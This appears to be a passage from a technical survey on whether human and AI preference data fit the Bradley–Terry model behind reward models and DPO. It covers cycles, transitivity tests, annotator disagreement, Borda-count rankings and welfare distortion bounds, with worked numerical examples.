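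Wills and colleagues use this to derive bounds on the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a predictor free to treat every pair separately. The logistic loss has limited curvature, so the excess is at most one eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. Setting that error to one third of the triangle-curl limits the excess of the best one-score model to at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A second term accounts for how well the chosen family of models can approximate the best scores. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

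The two-thirds cycle shows how close these bounds can be. When two responses are drawn independently from three equally likely ones, a third of the draws pair a response with itself, which adds no excess loss, so the average over all draws is 0.038 instead of 0.057. Two triples in 9 contain all three responses, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × (3 log 2)², or 0.961. The upper bound is then 0.040 and the lower bound, with δ at one third, is 0.018. The published proof also supports a factor of δ(1 − δ) in place of δ², which raises the lower bound to 0.036.

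The bounds are much looser when some preferences are nearly unanimous. If probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the upper bound is 2,500 times the lower one, so the theorem guarantees some loss but barely constrains its size. The theorem also excludes preferences of exactly 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.

Wills and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of feed-forward network that outputs one score per response, the approximation term shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider, but the triangle-curl term does not change because it depends only on the preferences. A finite dataset also introduces an estimation error, which more data reduces and a larger network can increase. Only a model that predicts pairwise preferences without reducing each response to a single score can avoid the triangle-curl term.

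A second theorem connects loss to accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the probability of the response that people prefer, relative to the other one. Accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess of 0.004 nats would allow a shortfall of nine percentage points, but in the example with 70%, 70% and 75% the shortfall is zero. Wills and colleagues prove these results but do not measure triangle-curl in any dataset, and they leave a way of estimating it to future work.

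Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss differently, according to which responses the reward model's features distinguish. A reward model converts each response into a list of features and then scores the features. One part of the loss arises when different responses have identical features. The other part, the agreement cost, arises when no scores can fit the preferences between distinguishable responses. In the two-thirds cycle, suppose A and C have identical features. The merged response beats B half the time, so every comparison becomes a tie. The agreement cost is then zero, and the lost distinctions account for the full 0.057 nats. If the features separate all three responses, the agreement cost accounts for all of it.

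They conclude that richer features can make matters worse by exposing more cycles, and in their experiments the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. The example suggests a narrower conclusion, because a scoring function that can take any form can ignore the added features, so adding them can't raise the lowest achievable loss. If the total loss rises, the cause must be limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scoring function.

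### Data that satisfy the model by construction

Pukdee and colleagues start from the process that generates the data, and make no assumption about what goes on in people's heads. Let P(x,A,B) be the probability that a record has prompt x, preferred response A and rejected response B. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences exactly when there is a positive function h for which

P(x,A,B) / P(x,B,A) = h(x,A) / h(x,B)

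for every pair that occurs. The left side is the odds in favour of A, and the reward is log h, so this factorisation is the log-odds condition in another form. Written this way, it shows what happens when developers draw preferred and rejected responses from separate sources.

Suppose the preferred response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one from p₋, independently once the prompt is fixed. The ratio becomes

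p₊(A) p₋(B) / [p₊(B) p₋(A)],

which factorises with h = p₊/p₋. The Bradley–Terry model then holds automatically, and the reward of a response is log(p₊/p₋). For example, if the preferred source writes A with probability 0.03 and B with probability 0.01, and the rejected source writes A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.02, then h is 3 for A and 0.5 for B. Among records that contain both responses, A is the preferred one in 6 out of 7.

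The Olmo 3 pairs written by a large and a small model come close to this design. If the two models write independently and nobody filters the pairs afterwards, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, so a good fit on such data is not evidence about human preferences. The reward then measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. It reflects any difference in their phrasing or layout, including differences that readers don't care about.

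By the same formula, the optimal policy under DPO would be proportional to π_ref × (p₊/p₋)^(1/β). If the reference policy generated the rejected responses and β = 1, the optimal policy is p₊, which imitates the preferred source exactly. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the policy exaggerates the differences between the two sources.

Independence is sufficient for reducing pairwise preferences to one score per response, but it isn't necessary. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, some independent process would produce the same preference probabilities, but the real data may have been produced differently. In the LLM-jp-4 data, for instance, the developers' selection and filtering make the two responses in a pair dependent on each other, but this dependence alone doesn't determine whether one score per response fits.

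Pukdee and colleagues warn in particular about preferred responses made by editing rejected ones, because dependence between the two responses is strongest there. They treat this dependence as a sign that the model may be wrong, but it can't prove that the model is wrong. If every response appears in only one edited pair, the comparisons contain no loops, so a separate score for each response could fit any preference percentages. A misfit would then arise only when the model generalises across pairs. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking with standard tests of conditional independence, but expect these to be hard to apply to data as complex as text.

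### Margin and connectivity

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a finite dataset may not be enough to recover the scores. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how well the learned scores order new responses. One is the margin, the true reward gap between two responses. An error smaller than this gap can't reverse their order. The other is connectivity, which measures how far agreement on the training pairs guarantees agreement on the test responses. It is zero when no comparisons link two groups of responses, because the data then don't determine the gap between the groups.

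Their bound combines the two. For any threshold k, the accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of k or more) − C/(k² × connectivity),

where C grows with the complexity of the family of models and shrinks with more data. In the synthetic experiments, low connectivity went with poor accuracy, while high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was highest when the rejected responses were only slightly worse than average, and it collapsed when they were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good.

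They also used features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
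| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite having smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the experiment covered only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data. The test labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that gives each response a single score, so they couldn't contain a cycle. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether human preferences fit one score per response.

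## Do real preference data meet that condition?

To test the log-odds condition directly, researchers need many people's judgments on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. In the example with 70%, 70% and 75%, they would need about 330 labels per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the log-odds don't sum to zero. For the two-thirds cycle, they would need about 25 labels per pair.

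Preference datasets contain far fewer labels per pair. In one of the four datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons have a single labeller and only a small subset have two or more. Jha (2026) needed several labels per pair for *Whose Gold?* and had to rule out two well-known datasets. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 came with combined scores for each response and no annotator identities, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

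MultiPref is among the better datasets for this purpose. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts, and each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It averages about two pairs per prompt, but a triple of responses needs three. With only four labels per pair, the standard error of an estimated preference probability can be up to 25 percentage points.

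Before training, some developers also remove evidence that preferences violate this condition. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) searches for preference cycles among similar prompts and responses, then corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a reward model checked against human judgements. A model that gives each response one score fits the cleaned data better than the original labels.

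### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses, at least one of them by a clear margin. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate label.

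Low agreement is compatible with one shared reward. If everyone has the same 73% chance of preferring one response, two people will agree only 61% of the time. A lasting difference between groups of annotators would be stronger evidence against a single reward, and Jha looked for one by comparing experts with crowdworkers. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups gave different labels on 23.6% of items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 comparable items from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5%.

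Jha takes these figures as evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but chance could produce reversals at this rate. Suppose there were no ties, and experts and non-experts all had an 82% chance of preferring the better response. Two people from each group would then name opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both groups were unanimous. Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by chance. The groups' majority labels differed in 48% of comparisons between models of similar quality and 51% of comparisons between models far apart. If the labels varied randomly around one shared reward, the groups should disagree less when the gap is wide. However, the gap is between the models' average quality, which may be a poor guide to the difference between two particular responses.

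### Human votes against a fitted Bradley–Terry model

There are many more votes per pair on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. However, the site ranks models instead of responses, and the votes on a pair of models concern many different questions.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests the Bradley–Terry model on 15,001 Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 74 pairs among 32 models. Bradley–Terry fits the 74 win rates with 31 free scores, which leaves 43 degrees of freedom. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the Bradley–Terry fit and a model with a separate probability for each pair. It would be about 43 if Bradley–Terry held, and the observed value was 70.6 (p = 0.007, from votes simulated under the fitted model).

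So the Bradley–Terry model fails the test, but not by much. The excess over chance is about 0.0009 nats per vote, roughly a quarter of the loss in the example with 70%, 70% and 75%. This excess may not reflect any individual's preferences, because pooling votes across prompts and people can create cyclic patterns, and the website chose which pairs of models to show.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test a more specific prediction of choice theory, that votes between near-copies will be more one-sided than the two models' scores imply. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicted, votes between different sizes from one generation 1.26 times,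 and votes between models from one lab 1.12 times. If these are factors on the log-odds, 1.37 raises a predicted 60% to 63.5%. The effect remained after checks for ties, prompts, topics and timing.

On held-out votes, the plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved this error. It also predicted held-out votes better overall, mostly because it modelled ties, but barely changed the leaderboard order. When Bakshi and colleagues froze the correction and applied it to newly released models, the gains in head-to-head odds were too small for their test to establish.

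The preferences in this failure form no cycle, but their strengths are wrong. This could matter for DPO because developers often sample both responses in a pair from the same model, as they did for LLM-jp-4. However, nobody has shown that similar responses behave in the same way as similar models.

Human answers to moral dilemmas fit a single score even less well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted a mixture of three Bradley–Terry models, each with its own set of scores. One set, which favours sparing children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which favours sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people over them, accounted for 26%. The third set accounted for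 the remaining 15%.

Psychologists have also tested directly whether human choices are transitive. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including a recent one on moral judgement, that found human choices transitive once the analysis allowed for random variation. Other experiments, going back to Amos Tversky's in 1969, found intransitive patterns. Even the studies that found transitivity tested weaker conditions than those of the Bradley–Terry model, which also determines how strong each preference is.

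### How a reward model's features affect the misfit

Dong and colleagues give an exact formula for their split of the excess loss. Let p be the share of people who prefer A to B, and q the share that a reward model predicts. Let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that the features φ can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss is then

average of KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ ‖ q),

where KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between two preference probabilities. The first term is the embedding loss, from distinctions that the features discard, and the second is the agreement cost, from preferences that no scores can fit.

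The split follows from writing log(p/q) as log(p/p_φ) + log(p_φ/q). The second logarithm is the same for all pairs with identical features, so averaging over those pairs replaces the p that multiplies it with p_φ. The same steps apply to the terms in 1 − p.

Richer features reduce the first term. If new features add distinctions without removing old ones, they split each group of indistinguishable pairs into smaller groups. Dong and colleagues prove that averaging over these smaller groups never increases the mean squared error relative to the true preferences, and that the embedding loss is at least twice this error.

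The second term can rise because finer features can reveal a cycle that averaging had hidden, as in the two-thirds example. The agreement cost is at least 1/18 of the average, over triples, of the squared sum of log-odds multiplied by the smallest p_φ(1 − p_φ) in the triple. For the two-thirds cycle, this lower bound is 0.012 nats, and the actual value is 0.038 nats with the same sampling. The proof that richer features make matters worse guarantees only that a lower bound on the amount of cyclic preference rises. The amount itself can fall from one step to the next.

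Another procedure trains the features and the reward together while shifting the responses towards those with high rewards. It does not guarantee that either source of loss shrinks, and it can settle only where the reward is the same for every response in the data. The total excess loss increased over ten rounds on synthetic data.

Dong and colleagues used three datasets of real preferences. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers compared to form preference pairs. Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human verdicts on conversations. The researchers converted each item into features with a pretrained text encoder, varied the number of features, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same features. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as features were added. The sum of the two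 was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, though the researchers say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

The rising agreement cost is good evidence that a single score misses something in these data. But preferences with a perfectly consistent order can also have a cost, so it isn't a count of cycles, which the paper doesn't report. In Sushi, each person's ranking is consistent by construction, so any cycle must come from combining different people's rankings.

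Extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss here, and the experiments measured loss on the data used for fitting. Any rise in the total is therefore most likely due to incomplete fitting. The DPO version used a fixed policy instead of training one to minimise the loss, so its agreement cost includes ordinary prediction error as well as conflict between preferences.

### AI judges

A judge who decided three comparisons by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports much lower rates for models judging long answers, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates may leave out triples classed as untestable, such as those where B beats both A and C, so that the remaining comparison can't create a cycle. If so, the matching coin-toss rate is at least 33%, and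 the judges compare even better with chance. But the published rates come without a Bradley–Terry baseline, and a judge with perfectly consistent scores and some randomness would also produce cycles among answers of similar quality.

Cycles can also come from the order in which a judge reads the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle if the pairs appeared as A then B, B then C, and C then A. Jha tested three open-weight judges on MultiPref and found that swapping the two answers reversed the verdict on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Verdicts also depended on the output format. When one judge answered with a bare digit instead of in a structured format, it matched its earlier label on only 47.2% of 500 items.

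According to Chawla and colleagues' summary, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that intransitive judgements make a ranking of models depend on the baseline model they are compared with. Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom itself by giving AI judges three answers to choose from, two of them near-copies. Under the axiom, adding a near-copy should leave the odds between the other two answers unchanged. It took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when choices were pooled over prompts. The shift was smaller within a single prompt.

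### What language models themselves prefer

In other experiments, researchers ask language models about their own preferences rather than asking them to judge responses. These experiments are indirectly relevant to DPO because language models now supply many of its preference labels.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, with 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples were cycles, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in choices simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry models. The Bradley–Terry model therefore misfits these data by predicting too many cycles. It treats every choice as a fresh random draw, but the language models ran on their least random setting and gave the same answer 96% to 100% of the time when asked again. On held-out pairs, the fitted scores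 predicted 69% to 83% of choices, which was 82% to 90% of the best accuracy that each language model's consistency allowed.

Chawla and colleagues got a less favourable result when they had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They measured how far the models' preferences fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which every one-score model with an increasing link function satisfies. As a baseline, they simulated data from one-score models whose link function they estimated from the choices, so a wrong link couldn't explain the result. The shortfall exceeded the baseline in nearly every case and remained significant when they held the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,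 but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Some of these violations reflect confusion about facts. Denver ranked third among the 50 cities in two of the orderings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in the main one. For that model, 13.8% of triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average.

Chawla and colleagues then held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture was essentially a single ordering.

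Wasson and colleagues asked five models to compare pairs of moral violations and choose the worse one. The violations covered seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers took the preference probabilities directly from each model's output probabilities, which avoided sampling noise.

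| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 | Models that met it after averaging, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One order, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 | 4 |
| One order, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 | 0 |
| A random mixture of consistent orders | 13 | 4 |

The first requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, is that the preferences form a consistent order. Coin tosses on all 21 pairs would produce one only 0.24% of the time, so 36 sets out of 60 is far more than chance would give. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the mixture in the last row, so at least 47 of the 60 sets can't follow Bradley–Terry exactly. But with no sampling noise, even a tiny departure counts as a failure, and the test doesn't measure how large the departure is.

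Presentation order had a large effect here too. Reversing it changed the ranking of the principles, or the violations found, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging over severity and order produced tidy rankings for four of the five models, but three of those rankings matched none of the model's individual sets. These tests used the first token of each answer, with no reasoning beforehand, so models that reason before answering might behave differently.

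### Telling cycles from noise

The averages in that experiment show that pooling can hide inconsistency, and the two-thirds cycle shows that pooling can also create it when each person is consistent. Suppose three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random. Their majorities form a cycle 5.6% of the time, and with very many voters the figure approaches 8.8%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labellers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Finding a cycle in a large dataset is therefore not strong evidence of anything. Counting the cycles has a drawback too, because the count need not fall as preferences get closer to a consistent order, as Okahara and colleagues note.

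Careless labels have a different effect. If three responses are spaced 1 apart in reward, and a fifth of labels are coin tosses while the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 68% of the time in each adjacent pair and the best beats the worst 80% of the time. Given the two 68% preferences, the model would require 83% for that last pair, so the log-odds condition fails even though the careful labels satisfy it. Fair coin tosses never reverse a majority in the whole population, so they can't create a true cycle, but they can create an apparent one in a small sample.

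Most statistical tests of transitivity assume that preferences are transitive and reject that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. With little data, such a test usually finds no violation, but that isn't evidence that preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak transitivity fails somewhere and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it.

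The test measures the evidence against both possible cycles in each triple of responses, A over B over C over A and the reverse. Each pair whose observed majority goes against a cycle adds 2n × KL(p̂ ‖ ½) to the evidence against that cycle, where n is the number of comparisons per pair and p̂ is the observed share. The test statistic is the smallest total for any cycle in any triple. If it exceeds 4.23, the test accepts weak transitivity at the 5% level. With three responses and 100 comparisons per pair, majorities of 60% in a consistent order give 4.03, just below the threshold, while majorities of 61% give 4.88 and pass.

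Toyoda proves that the 5% error rate holds for any number of items as the comparisons per pair increase. In simulations with 3 to 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the error rate stayed close to 5% in the hardest case, where an earlier test's error rate was well above 5%. The earlier test was generally better at confirming transitivity when majorities were only 55%. Toyoda didn't apply the new test to real preferences. The test needs equal numbers of comparisons on every pair, which preference datasets don't have, and passing it wouldn't show that the stricter Bradley–Terry condition holds.

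### Are the violations too small to matter?

The best evidence that they are comes from Chatbot Arena, where the misfit is only about a thousandth of a nat per vote and correcting for related models hardly changes the ranking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists near ties between answers that differ in style but hardly in substance as a common source of cycles, and these cycles do little harm because the answers are almost equally good. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a cyclic component to a reward model so that it could represent preferences that no single score can. With a small base model, this improved the score on the RewardBench 2 test by a modest 1.23%.

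Jha objects that a stable leaderboard is weak evidence about individual items. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed on many items but ranked six models identically, because their differences largely cancelled out. Jha estimates that switching between the two groups would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six, and 86% of the time on one of ten. Reward models and DPO both train on the label for each pair, so errors that cancel out in a model's average win rate can remain in the training signal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also lists subjective questions and conflicts between groups of annotators as sources of cycles, and in those cases the preferences on each side may be strong.

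## What does training learn when annotators disagree?

A population can depart from the Bradley–Terry model even if every person in it follows the model. Take two equal groups of annotators. One group gives responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 2, 2 and 0. Each person in the first group has an 88% chance of preferring A to B and no preference between B and C. Each person in the second group has no preference between A and B and an 88% chance of preferring B to C. Across both groups, the preference probability is 69% for A over B and 69% for B over C, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts 83% for A over C. The actual figure is 88%, because everyone has a reward gap of 2 between A and C. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of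 several.

### Where the derivation breaks

Shirali and colleagues divide annotators into types, each with its own reward function, and look for the policy that maximises the average reward across types minus the usual KL penalty. The closed-form solution still holds, with the average reward in the exponent. Taking logarithms and subtracting, as in the original derivation, gives

β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) = average over types of (reward of A − reward of B).

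DPO then applies the logistic function σ to this average gap to get the preference probability. This step fails because each type has its own gap, so the share of people who prefer A is the average of σ(gap), not σ(average gap). The two are equal when everyone has the same gap, and close when all the gaps are small enough for the logistic curve to be nearly straight.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case where the response that is better on average loses most comparisons. Suppose 70% of people favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 4. The average gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so B is better on average. But A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of comparisons, and DPO raises A relative to B. If the minority favoured B by 100 instead of 4, the average gap would be −29.3, but A would still win 51.2% of comparisons, because the minority already chooses B 98% of the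 time when the gap is 4.

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each person counts when rewards are linear in a response's features and the feature differences are normally distributed. The standard fit then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, up to a scale factor. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the chance that they choose the first response. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the choice is a toss-up and 0.018 if the reward gap is 4. The weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so their influence levels off as their preferences get stronger. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the standard fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences, but their formula implies that these people still have influence.

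### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating an alternative drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. By Ford's result, predicted and actual wins are equal at the best fit. In terms of the fitted rewards r, this means

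Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher fitted reward.

The reward that DPO fits is the implicit reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the ratios π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), not the probabilities themselves, therefore follow the Borda count order. This result assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted policy, and two responses drawn independently from the same distribution. The selected pairs in LLM-jp-4 do not meet the last condition.

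Developers sometimes collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks responses by a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward put responses in the same order when people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ when people disagree more about some responses than others. They can differ even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

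The disagreement arises because Borda count depends on where each person ranks a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

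### A medium-length summary that nobody strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

When annotators compare medium with long, those of type 1 give medium a reward 3 lower than long and choose it 4.7% of the time. The other two types give medium a reward 1 higher and choose it 73.1% of the time. Averaged over the three types, medium is chosen 50.3% of the time. By symmetry, medium is also chosen over short 50.3% of the time, while short and long tie. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count despite its having the lowest average reward.

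The log-odds around this triple are 0.013, 0 and −0.013. They sum to zero, so triangle-curl is zero and the pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. No test of fit could reveal a problem, yet the fitted rewards differ from the average rewards. A good fit shows that one score per response can reproduce the population's choices, but not that the score measures how much people benefit.

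With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each length a third of the time, a policy trained with DPO would write medium summaries 36% of the time. The best policy for average reward would write them less than 2% of the time and divide the rest equally between short and long.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Because a response's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with, uneven sampling can change the ranking, as it did in the two-thirds cycle. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. A and B appear equally often in the data. DPO ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%.

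The first response beats the second 49.8% of the time, but it beats the third 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the second. Increasing the third response's share therefore helps the first relative to the second. The reversal is tiny, with the fitted gap between the first two responses moving from about 0.004 one way to less than 0.001 the other. A bigger problem is that DPO treats these two responses as nearly tied in both cases, although the second has an average reward of 5 and the first only 4.5.

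Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. If a model phrases one answer in twenty ways, that answer appears twenty times among the responses that others are compared with. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity between texts.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party, assuming that answers followed Luce's choice model. Borda count ranked the third option highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. Average reward ranked "not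 at all likely" highest. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options also changed the Borda winner.

This question was selected as an illustration from the 1,519 that were checked. The Borda ranking was stable for most of them, but changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking on 306 and the top option on 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the ranking. The surveys recorded people's answers about themselves, not choices between two texts, so they show how opinions are distributed but not how often DPO goes wrong.

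### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm by distortion, which is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, taken for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that training can lose half the achievable utility. In the paper's model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (utility of A − utility of B)), where a larger s means that people choose more decisively.

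If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. Without a KL limit, the distortion of DPO is at most the square of this quantity.

| Steepness s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can rule out | Upper bound for DPO without a KL limit |
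| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The unavoidable part comes from populations in which a few people care a great deal. At s = 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is 2.5 times as high as any other's.

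A limit on KL divergence can make DPO's distortion grow exponentially in s. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, the data consist almost entirely of comparisons against a response c that the reference policy hardly ever produces. In an example with s = 10, 0.02% of people value b at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because the 0.02% strongly prefer it, so it gets the higher reward. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so the policy chooses b over a, even though a's average utility is 500 times as high. This requires a and b together to make up less than one in 10,000 of the sampled responses.

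Real datasets are unlikely to be that lopsided, but their responses often come from models other than the reference policy, as in the Olmo 3 pairs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the exponential case can get when the data come from the reference policy. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, no function of s limits DPO's distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises win rates instead of a score, keeps distortion to the unavoidable minimum in all these settings. These are all worst-case figures, and typical losses may be far smaller.

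### What anonymous labels can't reveal

No change to the loss can recover average reward from anonymous pairs alone. In the earlier case with a 70% majority, A won 51.7% of comparisons while B was better by 0.5 on average. A population in which everyone favoured A by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%. The two populations give identical data, so more labels wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that recovering average reward is impossible when people always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for any continuous preference model.

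Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, the majority on each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. They therefore fit scores that agree with as many labels as possible, replacing the logistic loss with a smooth approximation of the number of labels the scores contradict.

The test of this sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied their preferences over 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 comparisons, the estimator's ranking disagreed with the true average utility on about 8% of pairs, compared with 13% for the standard fit. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violation of it. It would still fail on the summary-length example, where the majority prefers medium-length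 summaries.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement, using a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. They trained it on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores in the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. They also tried scoring each response by the low end of its distribution. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, one version then rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. DPO has only one implicit reward per response, so it cannot represent such a distribution.

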